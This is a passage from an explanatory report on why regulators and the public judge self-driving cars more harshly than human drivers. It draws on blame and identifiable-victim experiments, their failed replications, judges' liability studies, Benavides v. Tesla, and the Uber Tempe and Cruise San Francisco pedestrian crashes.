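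In a later experiment with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues asked what share of American drivers a self-driving car or a human driver would have to beat. The average answer was 79% for the car and 68% for the human. These figures are ranks among drivers, so they can't be converted into a number of crashes or compared with Liu's ratio.

The demand could lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves, which estimated that introducing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But getting into a car is a private choice, and someone who would never ride in a robotaxi may not object to other people doing so. Neither research team asked participants what the law should require.

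Opinion polls have the same limitation, since most measure fear. Surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA) found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in an automated vehicle rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Shariff and colleagues connect the rise at least partly to widely publicized deaths in Uber and Tesla crashes. Fear has fallen slowly since then. In AAA's 2025 survey, 61% of drivers were afraid to ride and 13% said they would trust the car. The rise in 2018 is weak evidence that known victims can harden opinion about a technology, because a poll can't separate the effect of the victims from the effect of learning that the cars had failed.

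### Why people ask for more

One possible reason is that most people think they drive better than average. The median participant in the first survey by Shariff and colleagues believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did. In a second national survey, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. To someone who believes this, a car that is slightly safer than average seems less safe than driving themselves. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more from self-driving cars, and these ratings predicted their answers better than age or gender did.

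However, people's belief that they drive better than most may not be what causes their strict demands on self-driving cars. In the experiment with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. These participants placed themselves at about the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers than the others did, but almost as much of self-driving cars. The researchers had expected both demands to fall.

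That leaves distrust of the software itself. Psychologists call people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm, even when it performs at least as well as a human, algorithm aversion. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this by asking 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, both with the average safety record of human drivers. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, and lower trust rather than greater fear and dread accounted for the difference. In a further study, both trust and negative feelings helped explain why people were less willing to ride.

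Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff developed a different idea, betrayal aversion, in 2003. People react especially badly when something meant to protect them hurts them. Participants awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Shariff and colleagues recount that many also chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing the harm it was meant to prevent. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, the vaccine they chose was almost twice as risky (2% against 1.01%).

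If betrayal aversion applies to cars, the industry has made its position worse. Companies and officials have promoted automation as a way to eliminate more than 90% of road deaths, so every death caused by the software breaks a promise. Shariff and colleagues therefore suggest that advocates talk less about safety, though none of their experiments tested betrayal aversion in cars. Whether the reaction is a mistake is also disputed. *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2005) defended it against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had treated it as one of many moral rules of thumb that can misfire. A smoke alarm that starts fires does damage beyond the fire, because people who hear of it may stop installing alarms.

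None of these mechanisms needs an identifiable victim. The participants who set these thresholds had not read about a particular crash, and the vaccine's victims were purely statistical. The public could therefore want strict rules for driverless cars before one had hurt anybody, which weakens the part of the psychological explanation that depends on victims. A general distrust of algorithms can't explain why the law is looser for frontier models, because it ought to apply to them as much as to cars. The other two mechanisms fit cars better than frontier models. Most adults can compare a robotaxi with their own driving but have no such benchmark for a frontier model, and companies mostly sell chatbots as useful rather than as protection from danger.

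### What 967 judges did with the same accident

Judges are better subjects than the public for studying official decisions, because they are professionally trained and are supposed to ignore their feelings about a defendant. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave short cases to 967 judges, nearly all trial judges, at judicial conferences in the United States and Canada. The researchers estimate that over 90% of the judges present took part, a participation rate rarely reached in research on professionals.

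The defendant was always the same taxi company, which ran both self-driving and human-driven cars. The judges read that the two types of car had similar accident rates. A flash of light off a mirrored building made the road look clear to either the car's sensors or the driver, and the taxi hit a pedestrian.

The researchers gave 531 judges from Minnesota, Texas and Ohio a version in which the pedestrian was partly to blame. She was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone to check that her daughter was home from school. She suffered a badly sprained ankle, bruises and cuts. The judges divided the fault between her and the taxi company, assigning the company 52% when the car drove itself and 43% when a person drove.

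In the standard unit from the blame experiments, this is a *d* of about 0.37, between the gaps that Chu and colleagues found for their two crashes.

A nine-point difference matters more in court than on a rating scale because, in all three states, a plaintiff who bears more of the fault than the defendant gets nothing. If the pedestrian's losses were $10,000, a judge who put 52% of the fault on the company would award her $5,200, while one who put 43% on it would award her nothing. Of the judges who read about the self-driving car, 67% would have awarded her something, compared with 51% of those who read about a human driver.

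Another 436 judges decided only how much to award for pain and suffering. This time the pedestrian was a 31-year-old programmer in a crosswalk, and the company had accepted full liability. He had a concussion that affected his memory for about a year and was left with a stiff neck, severe headaches and numbness in one hand. The award should depend only on these injuries, which were identical in both versions.

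| Judges' decision | Self-driving taxi | Human-driven taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault placed on the company | 52% | 43% |
| Judges who placed at least half the fault on it | 67% | 51% |
| Average award for pain and suffering | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 of 172 | 21 of 167 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 23 of 172 | 15 of 167 |

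The average award was 29% higher for the self-driving car, but the medians were equal. The clearest difference was that fewer judges awarded nothing to the self-driving car's victim. The difference among awards of $1 million or more could be due to chance. A regression that allowed for the skewed awards and the many zeros still found a reliable effect of the type of driver (*p* = 0.007). But 97 of the 436 judges gave no figure, and many of them wrote that they had too little information.

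Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are biased against self-driving cars. They compare their result with an experiment in which people rated a gas release that killed fifteen people as more severe when it came from a factory than from a volcano. The same company owned both cars in the judges' study, which rules out the explanation that judges were simply charging a richer defendant more.

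Other explanations are possible. The judges may have thought that a software failure reflects decisions by engineers who had plenty of time to test for glare, while a driver had only an instant to react. Rachlinski and Wistrich admit that this would be a reasonable basis for assigning more fault. It would not justify higher compensation for the same injury, but the judges may have let their view of the company's fault influence the award, as mock jurors do. They may also have imagined that the self-driving car hit the man at a higher speed because it didn't brake.

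Details that should not matter had effects of a similar size. In Minnesota and Texas, the researchers named the human driver Brad, DeShawn or Bonnie. The company's average share of the fault was 39% with Brad driving, 43% with DeShawn and 47% with Bonnie, and the difference between how judges treated Bonnie and the self-driving car was not statistically significant. In the damages case, the gap came mostly from Republican judges, who awarded an average of $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one. Democratic judges awarded averages of $430,000 and $409,000. Only 86 of the judges identified as Republicans, so this result could easily fail to replicate, but it suggests that hostility to self-driving cars is not inherent in how judges think.

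### When the automated car did nothing wrong

In both of the judges' cases the taxi had made a mistake. People may also hold a robotaxi responsible for a crash that somebody else caused. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving-simulator study by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which another car clearly caused the collision. Participants who drove themselves blamed the other car, while those who used the automated system put blame on the system. In a survey by Liu, Du and Xu, people found a crash less acceptable if it involved a self-driving car, even when that car had not caused it.

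In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that participants judged the maker of an automated vehicle more liable for a crash that was not the vehicle's fault than they judged a human driver, or the maker of a human-driven car, in the same position. They support the explanation that an automated vehicle stands out, so people think more about what it might have done to avoid the collision, and once they have imagined a way out, they hold the company responsible for not taking it. This is more direct evidence for the role of imagined alternatives than the blame experiments provided.

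If regulators think in the same way, they could count a crash against a robotaxi company no matter who caused it. The federal crash-reporting order makes this easy, because companies must report qualifying crashes whether or not their vehicle was at fault, and the total doesn't show the difference. But counting such a crash against the company is not always unfair, because an automated car may need improvement if it could have avoided another driver's mistake and didn't.

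### Benavides v. Tesla

Before any of the large verdicts, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) predicted that juries would be especially harsh on automated vehicles and would award larger punitive damages, and award them more often, than in earlier defective-car cases. Awad and Levine expected juries to be too lenient toward manufacturers whenever a human shared control. A federal jury's August 2025 decision in *Benavides v. Tesla*, in Miami, gave some support to both predictions.

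On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

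The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

The experiments on shared control would predict this division of fault, particularly for a distracted driver. But the punitive award suggests a harsher judgment of Tesla, since it was nearly five times the compensation the company had to pay. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a jury that held the driver primarily responsible had no legal basis for such a punishment.

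The two findings are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because a share of fault measures how much each party contributed to the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. A company can contribute less than a careless driver and still deserve punishment, for example if it knew that drivers trusted its system too much. The results also fit the experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, in which people still blamed the company behind a self-driving car heavily after they had stopped blaming the car more than a human driver. Betrayal aversion could also have contributed, because drivers buy such systems partly to be safer.

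A single verdict can't show which of these was at work. There was no matching trial in which a human driver alone had killed Benavides, and such a trial would not have had a large company as the defendant. The jurors also knew that a young woman had died and a survivor was injured, but any fatal crash case has identifiable victims, so the verdict can't show whether such victims make people harsher on machines in particular.

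Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that on 9 July Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla the same day, also objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. It lists the appeal as pending. Three state governments have thus sided with Tesla against identifiable victims, even after a jury found the company liable, so officials do not always follow public blame.

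### Do regulators share the judges' bias?

Neither the surveys nor the experiments above tested the people who suspend permits and order recalls. One could argue that these regulators must be at least as harsh as judges. Rachlinski and Wistrich note that judges are generally thought to be better insulated from public pressure than regulators and legislators, so a bias found in judges should be stronger in officials who answer to a governor.

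But a regulator's job is also different in ways that could weaken the bias. The judges read less than a page about one accident and had to decide who should pay for it. The DMV can demand the company's data, ask engineers why the car failed and look at how the rest of the fleet behaves. The earlier finding that people stop blaming the machine more than a human driver as they learn the facts suggests this would help. Experience may help too, since the type of driver in the damages case seemed to matter less to judges with more years on the bench, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

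Having to give reasons is a weaker safeguard against bias than it seems. Rachlinski and Wistrich recommend that judges write opinions to expose indefensible biases, but they acknowledge that in their earlier study of executive branch judges, asking for an explanation did not reduce reliance on misleading intuitions. Those judges work inside government agencies, so of the people studied in this research, they are the closest to regulators.

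The best legislative example comes from Germany, which doubled the maximum liability for death or injury when it legalized automated driving. Rachlinski and Wistrich read this as a sign that the government considers these crashes more serious. But the legislature could have had a more practical motive. If nobody was driving, the victim has no careless driver to sue and may need more from the car's owner.

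Researchers could give officials at motor vehicle agencies the same crash file, changing only whether a human or software was driving, and ask what they would do. Choosing a fair human equivalent would be difficult. When a taxi driver injures someone, the state may take away that driver's license, but it doesn't normally stop the company's other taxis. Suspending a robotaxi permit stops the whole fleet, and even an unbiased official could justify that because the cars share the same software.

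## Experiments on identifiable victims and their failed replications

Jessica McClure, the child in the Texas well, differed from a statistical victim in several ways. People knew which child was in danger, and viewers had seen her picture and her family. She was a single victim, she would almost certainly die without a rescue, and no one else was at risk in that well. Any of these differences could explain why people cared so much. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi shares only some of them. She is a particular person and usually the only victim, but the public may never learn her name.

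### Which part of identifiability matters

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, made the first systematic attempt to separate these ingredients. Their first study gave 127 people scenarios written in pairs that differed in one ingredient. Some participants saw the scenarios separately and rated how important each was compared with other risks the government is responsible for. The others saw each pair side by side and chose between the two. Participants were judging public safety rather than giving to charity, so the study is closer to regulation than most later experiments.

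The share of the people at risk who could be saved mattered most. One program would save 25 of the 50,000 people who die in American traffic every year, and another would save all 25 who die at a particular highway interchange. When people rated the programs separately, 51% rated the interchange program higher and 15% the national one. When people saw the programs side by side and could tell that both saved 25 lives, 51% still chose the interchange program and 7% the national one.

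Certainty had a weaker effect. In one scenario, ten people would definitely die from contaminated yogurt unless someone found and treated them. In another, 1,000 people had each bought a yogurt that carried a 1% chance of killing them. People rated the certain deaths as more important, but this preference was not reliable when they compared the two scenarios directly. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that a company is easier to blame for contamination than for a little-known allergy, so blame may have produced part of the difference.

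Personal detail had no measurable effect. People were no more eager to send a helicopter for a young secretary on her way to visit her parents than for "a person". They also gave slightly more priority to finding a camper before a pesticide poisoned her than to finding someone already poisoned, although not spraying the field would also have kept the camper safe.

A second study, of 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, had a similar result. People gave more priority to protecting pedestrians at an intersection when the two deaths there each year were presented as two of the intersection's four than when they were presented as two of Pennsylvania's 1,700. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that the identifiable victim effect might simply be a preference for saving a large share of the people at risk.

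If Jenni and Loewenstein were right, a known victim is not necessary for strict robotaxi rules. People may prefer complete solutions, and suspending a company's permit removes all of the danger from its cars, while a safer crosswalk prevents a tiny fraction of road deaths. But the same preference should make people more willing to act against the worst frontier AI catastrophes, in which everyone is at risk. The preference also depends heavily on framing, as Jenni and Loewenstein warn. A person killed by a robotaxi can be described as one of a handful of robotaxi deaths or as one of tens of thousands of road deaths.

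### Donations to determined, named and pictured victims

Small and Loewenstein doubted that the share saved explained the whole effect. To test identification alone, they needed victims donors knew nothing about, since even a name or an age can attract sympathy. For *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, they gave 76 students $10 each in tokens and then had half of them lose the money by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew the loser's number just before deciding how much to give and others just after, but nobody learned whose number it was.

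Students gave an average of $3.42 if they had already drawn the number and $2.12 if they had not (*d* ≈ 0.60). The victim only had to be determined, meaning already chosen by chance. However, the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to ten students to a single version, so one or two unusually generous sessions could account for part of the gap.

They then tested the effect with a real charity. They paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 to complete a survey and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for families in need. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already decided which one to help or that it would decide. Neither version revealed the choice. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had decided and $2.33 if it had not, a difference (*d* of about 0.26) that was only just significant (*p* = 0.05). A separate group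 of students trusted the charity equally under both wordings, which makes it less likely that donors were wary of an unfinished plan.

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, added personal detail and varied the number of victims. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University how much they would give toward an expensive drug for either one sick child or eight. These are the average amounts, in shekels:

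| What students knew | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing personal | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Details raised the offers for a single child but not for the group, and only the version with a picture differed reliably from the anonymous one. Each average comes from about 30 students, whose offers varied greatly. Kogut and Ritov found the same pattern in a second study, with 112 students. Students also reported more distress about the single child when they had seen a picture (5.3 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.96), and more distressed students offered more.

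In the third study, which used real money, 78 students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one pictured child and 3.22 to eight pictured children. This is evidence that people give more to one child than to eight, but not that a name or picture raises donations, because the study had no anonymous victims for comparison.

The most famous experiment is by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people $5 each and gave them a request from the charity Save the Children, containing either statistics about hunger in Africa or a picture and short description of a hungry girl. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Those who didn't read the lesson gave an average of $2.83 to the girl and $1.17 in response to the statistics. Those who read it gave $1.36 and $1.26, so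 the lesson reduced donations to the girl and barely changed donations in response to the statistics.

In another of their experiments, donors who saw the statistics together with the girl gave $1.43, while those who saw only the girl gave $2.38. People who had just worked through arithmetic problems also gave her less than people who had just described their feelings. So even if the original effect is real, this kind of sympathy would be unlikely to sway an agency that has to compare costs, crash rates and alternatives. It would be more likely to sway legislators reacting to a news story.

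*The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out that the extra donations could have come from any of several differences between the experiment's two versions. The girl's version had a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her. The other version had bullet points, no picture and no such explanation, and it covered adults as well as children.

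### Punishing a known wrongdoer

A regulator who suspends a permit acts against a company, so experiments on punishment may be more relevant than experiments on charity. In *The Devil You Know* (2005), Small and Loewenstein found that people punish an identified wrongdoer more severely than an equivalent unidentified one, even when identification reveals nothing meaningful about the person. They proposed that emotional reactions of every kind are stronger toward an identified target. According to the summary by Small and colleagues, people were angrier at identified wrongdoers, and this anger helped explain the harsher punishment.

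This fits a robotaxi crash well, because everyone knows at once which company's car was involved. The developers of frontier models are also known, but nobody can say which of them, if any, will cause a catastrophe, so there is no determined wrongdoer to be angry with. On this account, the public would be stricter with Waymo than with OpenAI because Waymo's car has already done something, whether or not anyone knows who the victim is.

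The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its fit suggests. The wrongdoers in the experiment were people, not companies. Later research on identified offenders has produced mixed results, and in some studies people were more lenient toward an offender they could identify. Seeing a face may make an offender seem more human, which would hardly help a robotaxi company. Anger at known wrongdoers also can't explain why people blame machines more than humans in vignette experiments, because the human and machine drivers in them are equally specific.

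### What failed to replicate

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found a correlation of *r* = 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.10, or half the conventional threshold for a small effect. The effect was reliable mainly under favorable conditions, such as a request for money and a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for the situation, and few of these conditions apply to an adult pedestrian on a San Francisco street.

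Even this small average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect than ones that don't. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the same experiments with a method that allows for this publication bias. They estimated an effect of *r* = 0.002, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.004. They also calculated that the data were about 15 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one.

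Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that an estimate near zero from this method is not by itself evidence of no effect. The method averages over several statistical models, and some of them assume that the effect is exactly zero, which pulls the average down even when there is a real effect. The method's starting assumptions about the likely size of the effect can pull it down further. This is a reasonable objection to taking 0.002 literally, but it is not a reason to believe the effect is large, because the three largest studies in Lee and Feeley's collection found almost nothing even before any correction for bias. One of them had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004.

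Maier and colleagues also ran a new version of the experiment with the hungry girl. In the original, identifying the victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations. In the new version it accounted for 0.0%, with a 95% interval extending up to 0.3%. This was a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a changed procedure, so a defender of the original could argue that the changes explain the different result.

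That defense is harder to make against *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder and colleagues, 2024), which stayed close to Kogut and Ritov's second study. The researchers recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions, about 16 times as many people as in the original. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures, and said how much of an imagined $5 they would give. Neither identification nor the number of children reliably changed the offers, and there was no sign that identification mattered more for a single child. In an added condition, participants offered less to identified children described as Russian than to identified American ones (*d* = 0.24), so the experiment could detect a modest difference between victims.

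Majumder and colleagues raise several possible objections to their result. Kogut and Ritov had let students name any sum, while the new study capped offers at $5. The average offer was about $3, and many people offered the maximum, so the cap may have hidden some differences. The new study also used slightly distorted versions of the original photographs, and its participants were American adults rather than Israeli students.

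The cap is the best of these objections, but it can't explain why identification also failed to raise participants' distress, which they rated on the same 7-point scale that the students in Jerusalem used. If either of the other two objections is right, the effect depends on one set of photographs or one group of students, and such an effect could explain little of American regulation.

| Claim | Original result | Result in the 2024 replications |
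|---|---|---|
| People give more once chance or a charity has settled who the victim is | $3.42 against $2.12, and $2.93 against $2.33, in real money | Not tested |
| People give more to a pictured girl than in response to statistics | $2.83 against $1.17, in real money | No difference |
| People give more to one child with a name and picture than to one without | 84 against 47 shekels, hypothetical | No difference, hypothetical |
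| People give more to one pictured child than to eight | 6.37 against 3.22 shekels, in real money | No difference with hypothetical money; not tested with real money |
| People punish identified wrongdoers more | Harsher punishment and more anger | Not tested |

No replication from 2025 or 2026 has changed these findings. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online register, lists only one replication of *Sympathy and callousness* and one of Kogut and Ritov's paper, both the failed attempts from 2024. It lists no replication yet of the study by Maier and colleagues.

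Majumder's participants did still show one odd pattern, offering about as much to save one child as to save eight. People may be largely insensitive to the number of victims without being especially attached to one they can name. If so, a frontier AI catastrophe would get too little attention mainly because people respond weakly to its scale, rather than because it lacks identifiable victims.

### From charity to regulation

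A donor spends a little of her own money on someone in need, while a regulator makes a company bear a cost so that other people will be safer. Sympathy for a victim might not influence regulators the way it influences donors, and some early studies suggested that it could even backfire.

Hart and colleagues describe research by Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare programs more after seeing statistics on poverty than after seeing a story about one poor person. In an earlier experiment by Hart, people who read that climate change endangered many polar bears supported climate policy more than those who read about one bear. One explanation is that a story about an individual leads people to hold that individual responsible. News about one injured pedestrian can similarly lead readers to ask whether she was jaywalking. The judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment put much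 of the fault on a jaywalking pedestrian.

Because these studies rarely measured both donations and support for policy, Hart and colleagues measured the two together. In their first experiment, 924 Americans read an appeal about one struggling single mother, five, millions, or millions with one as an example. Participants said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate and whether they supported three bills in Congress on aid to single mothers. The number of mothers made no difference to donations or to support for the bills. Support for the bills was much higher when the mothers lived in the United States than when they lived in Kenya.

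The second experiment, with 1,085 people, again compared one hungry girl with many, this time with matching text and pictures. Donations, emotions and support for government aid still did not differ between the two versions. Hart and colleagues therefore found neither the usual effect on donations nor the reverse effect on policy. They acknowledge that their samples could reliably detect only effects about twice the size of Lee and Feeley's average, so a very small difference in either direction remains possible. They also cite Lesner and Rasmussen's study of direct-mail appeals, in which an identifiable victim did no better than statistics.

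A victim-based account of regulation requires concern for a known victim to spread to strangers who face the same danger, but none of these experiments shows that it does. In the Habitat for Humanity study, for instance, donors gave more to a family that would get the house. Hart and colleagues mention one experiment that is evidence against such a spread. An identified victim attracted more help if the money went to that victim than if it went to the victim's group, and suspending a robotaxi permit helps only the group.

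A pedestrian's name and photograph should therefore carry almost no weight in explaining why California is strict with robotaxis. Even on Lee and Feeley's uncorrected average, the identifiable victim effect is smaller than most of the gaps in blame between machines and human drivers. The effect of a determined victim deserves a little more weight because it appeared with real money and without personal details, but two modest experiments from 2003 are too little evidence for a theory of how states regulate. Anger at a known wrongdoer and the wish to eliminate a danger completely fit permit suspensions better, and neither requires the public to care about a particular victim.

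A known victim can still change policy without arousing extra sympathy. An injured person can sue and testify, which a statistical victim can't do, and the injury proves that the failure can happen.

The failed replications are less informative about the looser rules for frontier models. The anonymous children in these experiments were already sick or hungry, and participants had no reason to doubt that they existed. The victims of a frontier catastrophe are even more hypothetical than Schelling's hospital patients, because nobody knows whether there will be any. People might well care much less about deaths that may never happen, even if they care equally about named and unnamed children in hospital. The closest test is the yogurt experiment, where the preference for preventing certain deaths was fragile. But the uncertain deaths in that experiment had a known probability, unlike those in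 a frontier catastrophe.

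## Three pedestrian crashes: Tempe, San Francisco and Dallas

Self-driving cars hit pedestrians in Tempe, San Francisco and Dallas. Each crash had an identifiable victim, and two of the three victims died. Officials punished Cruise the most, even though its victim survived. The reasons they gave, and the order in which they learned the facts, help explain why.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo SUV approached at about 45 miles an hour. Uber had fitted it with experimental driving software, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to supervise it and take over if needed, so the car was under shared control. It carried no passengers.

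The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The main steps, from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), were these:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
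| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A warning sounds and the software begins a gentle slowdown |
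| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, with the car moving at 39 miles an hour |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane.

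Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. Vasquez got no warning when that second began, and by the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limit Uber had set. Uber had designed the car to slow gently in that situation rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

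Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the braking system on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

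Human supervision also failed. Vasquez was looking down toward the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of Herzberg throughout and would probably have had time to avoid her or slow down.

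But Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. In the fall of 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely watched the recordings. When managers did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber's testing division had no safety department or formal safety plan.

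The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.

### How Arizona responded to the Tempe crash

Uber stopped testing in every city right after the crash. On 26 March, eight days after Herzberg's death, Governor Doug Ducey had the state's transportation department suspend Uber's testing in Arizona indefinitely. Ducey had been enthusiastic about the technology, and earlier that month he had updated an executive order to allow cars with nobody at the wheel (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). He now told Uber's chief executive that the crash was "an unquestionable failure"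 to put public safety first.

Another reason Ducey gave bears directly on salience. He called the video that police had released from inside and outside the car "disturbing and alarming", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars* (2018). But the video was misleading. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much farther than it suggested, and Polk (2019), a county prosecutor who reviewed the case a year later, also thought it probably did not show events accurately. If anything, the error favored Uber, because a crash looks harder to avoid on a darker road.

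The speed of the decision fits the psychological explanation, because Ducey acted 20 months before the NTSB finished its report. The decision was also reasonable. All of Uber's Volvos ran the same software, so the next person to cross outside a crosswalk would have faced the same faults. Arizona also gave up little by suspending Uber's testing, since Uber had already parked its cars.

The episode fits poorly with the institutional explanation. Arizona required no application or safety review before a company tested a car with an operator inside, so, unlike California, it had no permit to suspend. But the governor had set the rules by executive order and could stop Uber with a letter. A state can therefore stop a company without a permit system, at least where one official has that much control over the rules.

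Herzberg's name and face were widely known, and her death led Arizona to punish Uber without demanding more of other companies testing automated vehicles. Waymo, Intel and Cruise were also testing in the Phoenix area, but Ducey's order named only Uber. In October 2018 he set up a research institute on automated driving, and in November 2019 the NTSB criticized Arizona for still having no safety-focused process for approving tests. The state's response was closer to anger at a known wrongdoer than to a wider concern for people who might be hit next.

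### The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez

The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked Polk's office, in another county, to decide whether to charge the company. In March 2019 Polk wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She returned the case for further review of possible charges and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Insurance Journal reported that Tempe police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable".

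Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, long after Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program, not the television show, and that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor answered that she "had one job and one job only", Newsday (2023) reported.

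Vasquez's conviction is weak evidence of the bias found in the experiments on shared control, in which people blamed a human supervisor more than the software when both had failed. Prosecutors had phone records and a video of her looking away from the road. To convict Uber, they would have had to prove that the company had committed a crime, and poor management is not necessarily a crime. Polk did not explain her reasons, so it is impossible to tell how much this mattered.

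In response to the same crash, Governor Ducey acted against the company and prosecutors acted against the employee. Criminal law can therefore treat a developer leniently while regulators treat it severely, because a regulator only has to decide whether the cars should keep driving.

### San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and drove away. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped.

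The software then may have made the woman's injuries worse. It had detected a collision but not that she was under the car, so it tried to pull over, which is usually sensible after a crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles an hour, and she was still underneath when it stopped again.

The next day Cruise briefed several government agencies. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, including some who gave the briefings, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission. None of them mentioned it to the DMV or NHTSA. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and the Cruise employees still did not mention the dragging.

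Quinn Emanuel attributed this partly to Cruise's fixation on the press. Early reports had wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision, and the company's leaders were so intent on correcting them that they told everyone about the Nissan and left out the dragging. The video Cruise showed reporters ended before its car reached the woman.

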